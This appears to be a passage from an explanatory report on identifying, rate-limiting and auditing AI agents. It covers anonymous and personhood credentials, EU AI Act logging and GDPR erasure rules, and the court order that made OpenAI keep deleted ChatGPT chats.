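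Where the agent runs also affects Ana's privacy. An assistant in her own browser uses her home IP address on every site. Agents in a data centre share a small range of addresses and run on the same software. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that this makes it harder for websites to tell honest users from malicious ones. Sharing addresses and software also helps to hide Ana among the other customers.

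Separate identifiers make it easy to escape a ban. If the pharmacy blocks `8f21...`, the agent can choose a new secret and return under a new identifier. The company that runs the agent could prevent this by assigning the identifiers itself and keeping a list of them. An investigator could then ask the company who `8f21...` was. But if Ana runs the agent herself, somebody else has to limit how many secrets she can have.

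### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that shows that its holder is a real person and nothing else. They set out what such a system must do and leave the choice of technology open. It could work like this:

1. Ana gives an issuer, such as a tax authority, evidence that she is a real person. The evidence has to depend at some point on the offline world, as a passport does, because software cannot turn up at a passport office.
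2. The issuer checks that it has not already given her a credential, then issues one. It stores as little about her as it can.
3. An online marketplace asks for proof of personhood. Ana's software answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the marketplace that she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
4. The software also supplies a pseudonym that is always the same at this marketplace and different everywhere else.
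5. The marketplace checks how many accounts that pseudonym already has, and allows or refuses another.
6. The credential expires after a while, or Ana has to prove again that it is hers. This limits the damage if someone steals or buys it.

The issuer knows that Ana enrolled but does not learn where she uses the credential. The marketplace learns that a valid holder has arrived and can link all of that holder's visits to its own site. Even if the two compare records, the credential does not let them connect the account to Ana.

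Each person can get only one credential from each issuer, so if the marketplace accepts five issuers, Ana could open five accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online.

They also want agents to use these credentials, partly because a fraudster's agent can disclose that it is software and still claim to act for a customer who does not exist. A marketplace could require each agent to show that it acts for a real person. It could also notice when one person's agents pose as rival bidders, because those agents would share a pseudonym.

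If GitHub had required a personhood credential, it could have suspended the person behind MJ Rathbun without learning their name, and they could not have returned with the same credential. But Shambaugh could not have sued them, because the credential alone does not identify the person behind an agent, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge.

People may also lend or sell their credentials. If a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to bots. A limit makes this less profitable, though someone who needs only one account can still rent one.

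### Revealing one fact from a document

Sometimes a service needs to know only one fact about a user, such as whether she is over 18. Selective disclosure lets her reveal that fact without showing the rest of her identity document. The digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer their residents by December 2026 support selective disclosure.

In a common method, the issuer combines each fact about Ana with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove that Ana is old enough to buy wine, her wallet sends the shop the signed list, the statement "over 18" and its random number. The shop hashes the statement and number together, finds the result in the list and checks the signature. The shop cannot recover her name from the other hashes, because the random numbers make guessing impractical.

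But the signature is the same each time, which makes it the universal identifier that Ana wanted to avoid. Two shops can compare signatures and see that they served the same person. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that an issuer can give her many single-use copies of the credential. This stops the shops from matching her, but the issuer can still recognise a copy if a shop passes it on. That is bad for Ana's privacy but useful to an investigator, who could take the copy to the issuer and ask for her name.

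Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent both kinds of matching. Porcelli describes one scheme that takes less than a second on a phone, but the EU's reference wallet app does not enable it.

### Tokens that limit an agent's requests

Many websites mainly want to stop one user's agents from making thousands of requests. They can do this with tokens that don't identify anyone. Cloudflare describes how this would work for agents, using a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign something without seeing it:

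1. Ana logs in to her AI company, which confirms that she has not used up her allowance of, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. Her agent picks a random number, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number.
4. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and signature together are the token.
5. The airline checks the signature and makes sure it has not seen the number before.

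The issuer never saw the original number, so it cannot recognise the token even if the airline sends it back. This also makes abuse harder to stop. If Ana's agent attacks the airline's site, the airline can reject that request but cannot cancel her other 99 tokens. She also cannot safely use one token at two sites, because the sites could match the number and link her visits.

Anonymous Credit Tokens, a newer design, replace the many separate tokens with one credential that contains a hidden counter. At each visit, the website checks that the counter is above zero, changes it without seeing its value, and returns a new credential. The agent must wait for the new credential before making its next request.

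*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) specified an alternative called ARC that allowed several requests at once. An IETF working group abandoned ARC on 22 July because the group could not find an attractive version that would keep requests unlinkable against quantum computers. The concern is reasonable, because a website could store today's requests and link them years later.

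### Proposals for browsers and bots

Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes PACT, a design that Mozilla began sketching in May with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. A company that already knows Ana, such as a VPN service she pays for, acts as an "Anchor" and gives her browser tokens called Endorsements. At the airline's site, the browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential with a hidden balance. The airline, or a "Moderator" that acts for several sites, raises the balance after good behaviour and lowers it after bad, and can cut off an abusive visitor by not returning an updated Credential.

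The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts vouched for Ana, but not which one. If websites could see all her Anchors, the combination might identify her. For example, a local newspaper, a diabetes forum and a small bank may have only one user in common. Because the Anchor is hidden, every newcomer has to start with the same access, in practice the level that suits the least reliable Anchor.

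Under PACT, an agent could carry its user's Credentials, so its bad behaviour would reduce the user's own access. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent could become an Anchor and vouch for it.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the same technology to bots. An Anchor might check that a bot's operator is a registered company. The bot then proves to a website that it has the Anchor's approval and supplies a number that depends on the website's name and the current time window, so the website can limit each bot to one Credential per window. Rescorla and Barnes based their April version on ARC, which would have made requests beyond the limit linkable, but they switched designs in July.

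The system's designers say it supports rate limits but not lists of banned bots or audits of a bot's behaviour. If the airline cuts off an agent, the agent can probably get a new Credential when the next window opens. The Anchor could refuse to renew its approval, but the airline cannot tell the Anchor which of its customers misbehaved.

### What companies could learn by comparing notes

Porcelli proposes a "Clear Human Web", a group of sites that admit only visitors a person has vouched for. An issuer checks a person's EU wallet once per period and blind-signs a fixed number of tokens, and each session at a site uses one token. The token reveals to the site only that someone with a valid identity document vouched for the visitor.

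Even if a site and the issuer cooperate, they cannot match a token to a person, but they can compare when people collected tokens with when someone visited the site. If 10,000 people collect tokens in a month and one of them does so two seconds before someone visits a clinic's website, the timing suggests who the visitor was. Porcelli therefore has the browser collect tokens well in advance. A government that ran the issuer would know who had collected tokens and how often, though not which sites they visited.

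The token limit is meant to cap how many sessions each person can open at a site. With three accepted issuers and 30 tokens from each, the cap would be 90 sessions per period. But current wallet rules let people create several pseudonyms at one issuer, so someone could collect another 30 tokens under each new pseudonym.

The design also hides whether software is acting. Ana may let a program spend her tokens, and the site cannot tell its visits from hers. Amazon would learn that a person had vouched for the visitor who bought Ana's hat, but not that an assistant chose it. The company that runs the agent could sign the agent's web requests to label it as well.

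### Identity escrow

None of these anonymous designs would have given Shambaugh a name. Identity escrow, a term that the cryptographers Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank introduced in 1998, would make it possible to find one. A third party can reveal the user, but is supposed to do so only under conditions set in advance. One version would work as follows:

1. An issuer checks Ana's identity and puts her name in a signed credential.
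2. When her agent places an order, its software encrypts her name with the third party's public key. The result looks different each time, so shops cannot match it.
3. The software adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name is the one in the credential. Otherwise Ana could encrypt a false name.
4. The shop checks the proof and stores the encrypted name with the order.
5. If the order proves fraudulent, an investigator takes the record and a court order to the third party, which decrypts the name.

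The cryptography determines who can decrypt the user's name, but people have to judge whether the conditions for doing so are met. The system could split the key between a court, a privacy regulator and a consumer group, so that at least two of them must cooperate to decrypt the name. This protects users if one body is dishonest or careless, but not if a government orders all three to comply.

A stolen key could expose every name that shops had ever stored under it. Systems for authorised disclosure attract attackers. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. Destroying old keys limits the damage but also prevents investigators from later recovering the names stored under them.

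Escrow can also expose the wrong person if the holder lent the credential to someone or had it stolen. If Ana's travel company made the mistake, revealing her name does not explain it.

### Which aims conflict

The table compares the designs when the user also runs the agent, as on a private computer. If a company runs the agent, the company's logs may identify the customer regardless of what information the website received.

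| Design | Can a service block a repeat offender? | Can an investigator reach the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier everywhere | Yes, if the operator cannot easily get another | Yes, if a registry links it to a name |
| Self-made identifier for each service | No, because the operator can make another | No |
| Selective disclosure | Yes, unless each copy is for a single use | Yes, if the issuer keeps records and cooperates |
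| Personhood credential | Yes, until the operator gets another credential | No |
| Blind-signed tokens | Only for the current session | No |
| PACT | Yes, until the operator gets a new Credential | No |
| Escrow added to an anonymous credential | As for the credential | Yes, if the key holders agree |

Some of these aims conflict in any design. If an investigator can find out who ran an agent, then someone can identify that person, and the person's anonymity depends on how whoever holds that power behaves. Escrow can divide this power but not remove it. Auditing everything one agent did at ten services also requires linking its records, so no design can allow the audit and make linking impossible for everyone.

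A separate identifier for each task is a reasonable compromise. The trace identifier `trip-77` would link three companies' records of one flight without linking them to next month's pharmacy order. But AUDIT's sample records also identify the principal as `ana`, which the companies would have to replace with a different label for each task.

Blocking offenders, by contrast, does not require identifying them. Porcelli cites Nymble, an earlier system that let websites block misbehaving users of anonymity networks without learning their addresses. A personhood credential could let a single site do the same, and a shared PACT Moderator could reduce an offender's access at many sites without linking the visits. The Clear Human Web cannot yet block offenders this way because no current wallet limits each person to one lasting pseudonym per site, though Porcelli expects a later version to be able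 to.

A simpler arrangement would already work for an agent that a company runs. The travel company could sign its agent's requests and give Ana a different customer number at each website. The airline would know which company to complain to and could block Ana's agent, but it wouldn't learn who she was until she bought a ticket. The travel company would still know about every trip, including the one to the job interview.

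## Logging duties and erasure rights in European Union law

The travel company that knows about all of Ana's trips must also decide how long to keep its records of them. Two European Union laws affect that decision. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require companies to keep the logs of certain AI systems for at least six months. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it.

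### Providers and deployers

Most duties in the AI Act fall on providers and deployers. *Article 3* of the Act defines both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The deployer is therefore usually the agent's operator, although the Act uses "operator" more broadly, to include providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

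If a lender buys an agent that assesses loan applications, the software company that sells it is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds the agent itself is both. Someone who runs an agent at home as a hobby, as MJ Rathbun's operator may have done, is probably not a deployer.

The logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Neither list includes booking flights or buying hats, so these rules would not require Ana's travel company to keep logs.

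The boundary can be unclear. A system with a listed use is exempt if it does only minor preparatory work, unless it profiles people, as a credit assessment normally does. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### What the logs must contain and who keeps them

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after its release and the deployer monitor it in use.

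The law sets a detailed minimum list of what to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. The provider of an AI loan agent has to work out whether the general logging rule requires a record of every tool call or only of the main steps.

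Article 19, in the copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets a matching rule for deployers.

Banks and other financial institutions that follow EU governance rules must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. The sentence that sets this duty doesn't repeat the six-month minimum, so a bank would have to check financial law for how long to keep the logs.

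Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep logs only if the logs are under their control, which leaves a gap. A loan agent may send an applicant's details to a model at another company that is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer. The articles do not oblige that company to keep its copy of the exchange. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion depended on this kind of record.

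### No common identifier

Article 12 of the AI Act calls for traceability of a single system's functioning. The Act does not require companies to use a common identifier for an agent or to join their logs, so a lender and a credit-reference company could both comply while giving the same application different numbers and recording times in different formats.

Some other rules help a little. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but each entry covers a system, not its running copies. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models and tools, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to require a model company to log the lender's case number with every request, but the Act doesn't require this.

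The AI Office, part of the Commission, can order companies within its remit to retain data it needs to check compliance, but this helps only if the data still exists. The Office would also still have to match the companies' logs by hand. Technical standards for the AI Act could eventually include a shared log format, but they are late.

### The postponed dates

That lateness is one reason the logging duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

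Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must bring such systems into compliance by 2 August 2030.

Agents change often, so this exemption could cause disputes. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A provider that planned from the start to swap models every few months might argue that no swap is a significant change. An old loan agent could then remain exempt from the logging rules for years after most of its original software had been replaced.

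### Six months of records in less than a gigabyte

Plain action records are so small that saving disk space is not a good reason to delete them. Suppose the lender's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each produces a 2-kilobyte record, several times the size of the sample records for Ana's booking. The records would take up 4 megabytes a day, about 0.7 gigabytes in six months and about 15 gigabytes in ten years, which fits on a phone.

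At 500 kilobytes each, 2,000 screenshots a day would take up about 180 gigabytes in six months, which still fits on an ordinary disk. Complete transcripts of long-running agents can be even larger. But for plain action records, privacy limits retention more than disk space does, because the 0.7 gigabytes contain about 364,000 records, many of them about people who applied for loans.

### Retention, access and erasure under the GDPR

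The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A log may need to show that an agent checked an applicant's bank statement, but it probably doesn't need a copy of the statement. The storage limitation principle restricts how long the company can keep data in a form that identifies someone. The GDPR sets no general time limit, so the company has to choose one and be able to justify it.

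People can also ask a company for a copy of their data, the purpose for which it uses the data and the recipients. The company normally has one month to answer. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2023 made this right more useful for tracing. In a case about the Austrian postal service, the court held that a company must usually name the actual recipients when asked, rather than just give a category such as "IT companies". In the other case, a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S wanted to know who had looked at his data. The court held that customers can learn from the logs when and why the bank's staff looked at their data, but usually not which employees did.

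An affected person can therefore get the names of other companies in an agent's chain and send each one a request. This is slow, but it requires no common identifier, lawsuit or investigator. It works only if the companies still have the data, and under a recital in the GDPR, they should not keep personal data solely to answer possible requests.

The right to erasure applies, among other cases, when a company no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after a person objects. The company may still keep data it needs to comply with a legal duty under EU or member state law, or to bring or defend legal claims. A preservation order from an American court, such as the one that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, does not count as such a duty, although the exception for legal claims might cover some of the data.

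The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where another law requires a company to keep the data, so each rule depends on the other. A company can probably refuse to erase required logs for the first six months, because the GDPR sets no shorter fixed period that would override the minimum. Courts have not had to decide this because the duty to keep logs has not yet taken effect.

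### A refused loan

In January 2028 Clara applies online for a loan of 8,000 euros. The ordinary logging rules apply because the lender is not a bank and its agent came onto the market after 2 December 2027. The lender tells her, as the law requires, that a high-risk AI system will help decide. The agent reads her application and bank statements, gets a score from a credit-reference company, sends the details to a model run by another company and refuses the loan.

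In month 2 Clara asks why. The GDPR gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision that software makes alone and that affects her significantly. In a 2023 case about the German credit-reference company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A 2025 case involved a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The court held that the company had to explain how it had actually used the customer's data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

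The European Union's 2023 directive on consumer credit also entitles applicants to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a third right, to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, but it applies only where other EU law gives no such right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore considers it relevant only to people the GDPR's right does not cover.

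The Omnibus postponed the chapter that contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its start date of August 2026 still seems to stand. But with the classification rules delayed, it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 for a credit decision before December 2027. The delay does not affect Clara, who applied in 2028.

To explain the refusal, the lender needs the data the agent used, the score, the software version and any threshold the score had to reach. A log entry showing only "refused" at 14:02 would be of little use, and running the agent again would be a poor substitute for these records.

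In month 8, after the six-month minimum has passed, Clara asks the lender to erase everything. The table shows what the lender can do with each record, assuming no national rule requires it to keep the record longer.

| Record | Month 2, when Clara asks for an explanation | Month 8, when she asks for erasure |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's automatic log of the agent's actions | Must keep | May keep what it needs for a claim; whether the system's purpose can justify a longer duty is unsettled |
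| Application data and credit score used in the decision | May keep, and needs them for the explanation | May keep what it needs for a claim; must delete the rest |
| Irrelevant details from her bank statements, such as a payment to a clinic | May not keep; unsettled if the automatic log contains them | May not keep |
| Refusal letter and the lender's explanation | May keep | May keep while a claim is possible; how likely the claim must be is unsettled |
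| The model company's copy of the exchange, held for the lender | May keep only as the lender's instructions or the law allow | Must delete if the lender has no remaining ground to keep it |
| Hash of a log entry in a shared transparency log | May keep | Unsettled |
| A short note that Clara asked for erasure | Does not exist yet | May keep, to show that it dealt with her request |

The payment to the clinic is a difficult case in month 2 if the agent copied it into the automatic log. The AI Act seems to require the lender to keep the log, but the GDPR does not allow the lender to keep data it never needed. The lender can avoid this conflict by designing the log to leave such details out. If it failed to do so, blacking out the payment and keeping the rest of the entry would be sensible, but nobody has established that this satisfies both laws.

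The exception for legal claims is the hardest to apply in month 8. Clara might still sue for discrimination, and if she showed facts that suggest it, EU equality law could require the lender to prove that it did not discriminate. That gives the lender a good reason to keep the score and the decision log, but it doesn't justify keeping all her bank statements or using her application to train the next version of the agent. Limitation periods vary by country and type of claim. Germany's ordinary period is three years, counted from the end of the year, so a lender there might want to keep some records until the end of 2031.

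Clara should also be careful about requesting erasure, because the records may be the best evidence for her own claim. She could get a copy first. If she needs the data for a claim, she can also ask the lender to restrict it, which means the lender stores it but can do little else with it.

After the lender erases Clara's data, the credit-reference company may still hold it. That company makes its own decisions about the data it holds, so she may have to send it a separate request. The GDPR requires the lender to tell each recipient about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but the recipient has to find the matching records before it can act. The lack of a common case number makes those records harder to find, which hinders erasure as well as tracing.

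### Pseudonyms and separate identity tables

The lender can keep names out of its log by storing them in a separate table:

```
Action log
  case 48213 | 2028-01-10 14:02 | score 412 | loan refused

Identity table
  case 48213 | Clara Weber | born 1991-03-07
```

Engineers who maintain the agent see only the log. A few staff can open the identity table when an applicant or an authority asks about a case. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation, which means processing data so that nobody can link it to a person without additional information kept separately.

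When Clara asks for erasure, the lender can delete her row in the identity table and keep the log, but this doesn't necessarily make the log anonymous. If her entry also contains her postcode, her exact salary and the date of her last job change, someone could probably work out who she is. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. Under these, deleting the additional information, such as Clara's row, makes the remaining data anonymous only if that data meets the usual test for anonymity.

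Austria's data-protection authority accepted in 2018 that a company could fulfil an erasure request by anonymising the data, provided that neither the company nor anyone else could restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. To anonymise Clara's log entry, the lender would probably have to delete her name and replace the exact figures with ranges.

Pseudonyms can also reduce what outsiders learn. In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case in which the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors under code numbers. The court held that pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify the people. The data remained personal for the agency, which had the key, and the agency should have told people in advance who would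 receive it. The lender could therefore send coded logs to an outside auditor with less risk, but it would still have to tell applicants about the auditor and answer their requests.

### Deleting the key

Backups make erasure difficult because a company may have copies of its log on several servers and old disks. One solution is crypto-shredding. A lender, for example, can encrypt each applicant's records with a different key. To erase one applicant's records, the lender destroys that applicant's key, which makes every copy unreadable at once.

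Destroying the encryption key suits tamper-evident logs particularly well, because deleting an old entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. If the chain contains hashes of the encrypted entries, the lender can destroy Clara's key and leave the entries in place, so an auditor can still check that nobody has altered or removed them.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, considered this approach in 2018 for blockchains, where nobody can remove old entries either. It found that destroying the key comes close to the effect of erasure but is not strictly erasure, and that someone still had to assess whether the two were equivalent under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. It treated encrypted personal data as still personal and advised against putting personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data-protection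 principles.

That caution seems right for records that must last a long time, because methods of breaking encryption improve. Erasure probably fails more often because someone forgot a copy of the key or because a search index holds the text unencrypted. With an ordinary log, the lender can and should also delete the encrypted entries once the audit period ends.

### Keeping only a hash

A company can also delete a record and keep its hash. Nobody can calculate the record from the hash, but someone may be able to guess it. The past hundred years contain fewer than 40,000 possible dates of birth, and a laptop can hash all of them in less than a second. If the lender stored a plain hash of Clara's date of birth, anyone who had it could find the date by looking for the matching hash.

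In a 2019 joint paper, Spain's data-protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, generally treated hashing as pseudonymisation. They warned that it makes data anonymous only under strict conditions, because the risk of re-identification depends on how many inputs are possible and what other information is available.

Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents such guessing, as in selective disclosure. If the lender later destroys both the record and the random number, the hash reveals almost nothing about Clara. CNIL accepted in 2018 that what remains is no longer personal data if the mathematical method is suitable. A transparency log could keep such a hash in its Merkle tree without breaking the proofs for everyone else's records.

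But the hash would also stop being useful as evidence about Clara's loan. If she sued the lender in month 12, the hash would show only that a record had once existed, and possibly when. She could prove what it contained only if she had asked for a copy and the random number before month 8.

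## ChatGPT's memory, deleted chats and the court order to keep them

Clara's lender can plan its deletions around laws it knows in advance. OpenAI had a similar plan for ChatGPT. When users deleted chats, it removed them from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025 a court in New York ordered it to stop, and for more than four months the company had to keep deleted chats.

ChatGPT also has a memory, which is information from earlier conversations that it uses in later ones. As that information changes, ChatGPT can respond differently to the same request, so anyone reconstructing one of its decisions may need to know what its memory contained at the time.

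### What deletion removes

Information about a ChatGPT user can be in three places. The chat history lists past conversations that the user can open. The memory holds information that ChatGPT may use to personalise later answers. OpenAI's own logs, which users cannot browse, contain copies of prompts and answers.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats directly, and what it takes from them changes over time. The table is also based on OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

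| What the user does | Effect on memory | Effect on chat history | What OpenAI may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | The chat disappears at once | The chat, for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it | Past chats that mention it remain | A log of the memory, for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | ChatGPT stops drawing on past chats, but saved memories remain | None | What it had remembered from those chats, for up to 30 days |
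| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | None | The original source |
| Archives a chat | The information can remain | The chat leaves the main list | The chat, until the user deletes it |
| Uses a temporary chat without saving it | No new memory | The chat never appears | A copy, for up to 30 days |

The 30-day limits on deleted chats have exceptions for legal and security reasons, and for data that OpenAI has separated from the user's identity.

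Suppose Ana tells ChatGPT that she has diabetes and uploads a letter from her doctor. If she deletes only the chat, ChatGPT may keep recommending restaurants for diabetics. To prevent this, she also has to delete the saved memory and, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, any separately saved copy of the letter. If she has connected an email account with messages that mention her diabetes, she has to disconnect it too.

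She can't easily check that she has found everything. ChatGPT can show a summary of what it remembers and a list of sources under an answer, but OpenAI says both may be incomplete.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to train models. Other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users, and users' chats are the best evidence of how often that happens.

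In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI preserve its chat logs. She refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, notes that OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep those chats without a court order. She directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all the logs it would otherwise delete, even where users had requested deletion or privacy laws required it.

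According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and most companies that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or companies with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never logs the prompts they send or the answers it returns.

Zero data retention protected these companies better than a promise to delete, because a court cannot order a company to keep logs it never made. But it also leaves the model company with no prompts to give an investigator. If Ana's travel company had such an agreement, only the travel company could have kept them. Even without the agreement, OpenAI normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days.

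### Whether deleted chats are different

The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the chat afterwards. If so, the chats OpenAI ordinarily kept would understate how often this happened. They also argued that OpenAI should have suspended its routine deletion when the Times sued, because companies in American lawsuits must preserve relevant evidence.

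In its brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) called the paywall theory speculative. It compared the order to forbidding Gmail users to delete emails in case some contained a copied article. People use ChatGPT to plan household budgets and write wedding vows, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI also pointed out that it already kept many billions of chats that the publishers had not analysed, and that by the publishers' estimate only 0.006% of the data might be relevant.

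OpenAI offered an alternative in which experts would compare two anonymised random samples, one of chats it ordinarily kept and another that also included chats it would have deleted. The publishers rejected the offer, although the comparison would have addressed the main factual question with less intrusion on privacy than keeping everything. The court later ordered its own sampling exercise, but the results are confidential.

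OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI would keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It would also keep preserving chats from certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on.

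In an update that October, OpenAI said that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The range probably starts in April because chats that users deleted late that month were still in the 30-day period before permanent deletion when the order arrived. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore could not assume that it was gone by July, or even by the end of the year.

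### The 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats. They first asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. It is therefore separate from the collection of deleted chats that alarmed users in May.

The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had promised to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) wanted to search it for runs of words that also appeared in the publishers' articles and provide only the chats that might be relevant. If the 0.006% estimate held for this sample, that would be about 1,200 chats.

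The publishers replied that removing identifying details already protected users, and that a court order restricted who could see the data (News Plaintiffs, 2025). They denied having conceded that almost all the chats were irrelevant. They cited OpenAI's research, which suggested that 14% to 24% of users searched for information about people, current events, products and recipes, all subjects that news publishers cover. Many chats could therefore be relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper, even if few contain a copied sentence.

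On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million logs, because OpenAI had not explained why these protections were inadequate. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that it should be allowed to search the logs first, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026.

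OpenAI had meanwhile delivered a version of the chats in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Chats with the names removed can show how often ChatGPT copied articles, but they would be of little use for tracing one decision. If someone had redacted Ana's chat like this, an investigator might not be able to find it or see which city she had asked for.

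In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats it had selected as a sample because they no longer existed. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs efficiently when it already had tools to do so. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury what OpenAI deleted.

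MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its reply, denied blocking access to evidence and accused the publishers of trying to avoid having to prove their case. In September the Times asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The case was still open when OpenAI updated *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* at the end of October.

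### A purchase based on a deleted memory

The court case is about what ChatGPT told millions of people, so a large sample can provide useful evidence. But resolving a dispute over one agent's action requires the records of that action, including the memory that influenced it.

Suppose Ana now uses an assistant with retention rules like ChatGPT's. In February she mentions that her sister has moved to San Jose, California, and the assistant saves this as a memory. On 4 May she types "book me a flight to San José", meaning Costa Rica, and the assistant buys a ticket to California. On 6 May she notices the mistake and deletes the memory so that the assistant won't repeat it. On 10 June she asks for a refund.

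The company that runs the assistant repeats her request, and this time the assistant picks Costa Rica. The company might wrongly conclude that its software works and that Ana chose California herself. The log of the deleted memory won't help, because its 30-day retention period ended on 5 June.

If Ana kept the February chat, it shows that she mentioned her sister, but not that the assistant used this fact in May. A list of sources under the assistant's answer might show that it did, but ChatGPT leaves these lists out when a user shares a conversation by link. Under Chan and colleagues' proposed rules for instance IDs, the assistant could keep the same ID after the deletion, so the ID alone would not show that anything had changed.

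A dated snapshot would solve most of this problem. At the time of purchase, the company could store a short record like this:

```
time:         2026-05-04 10:12
request:      book me a flight to San José
memory used:  sister lives in San Jose, California
              (saved 2026-02-11 from a chat with Ana)
model:        assistant-model-7
action:       buy ticket to SJC, 210 dollars
```

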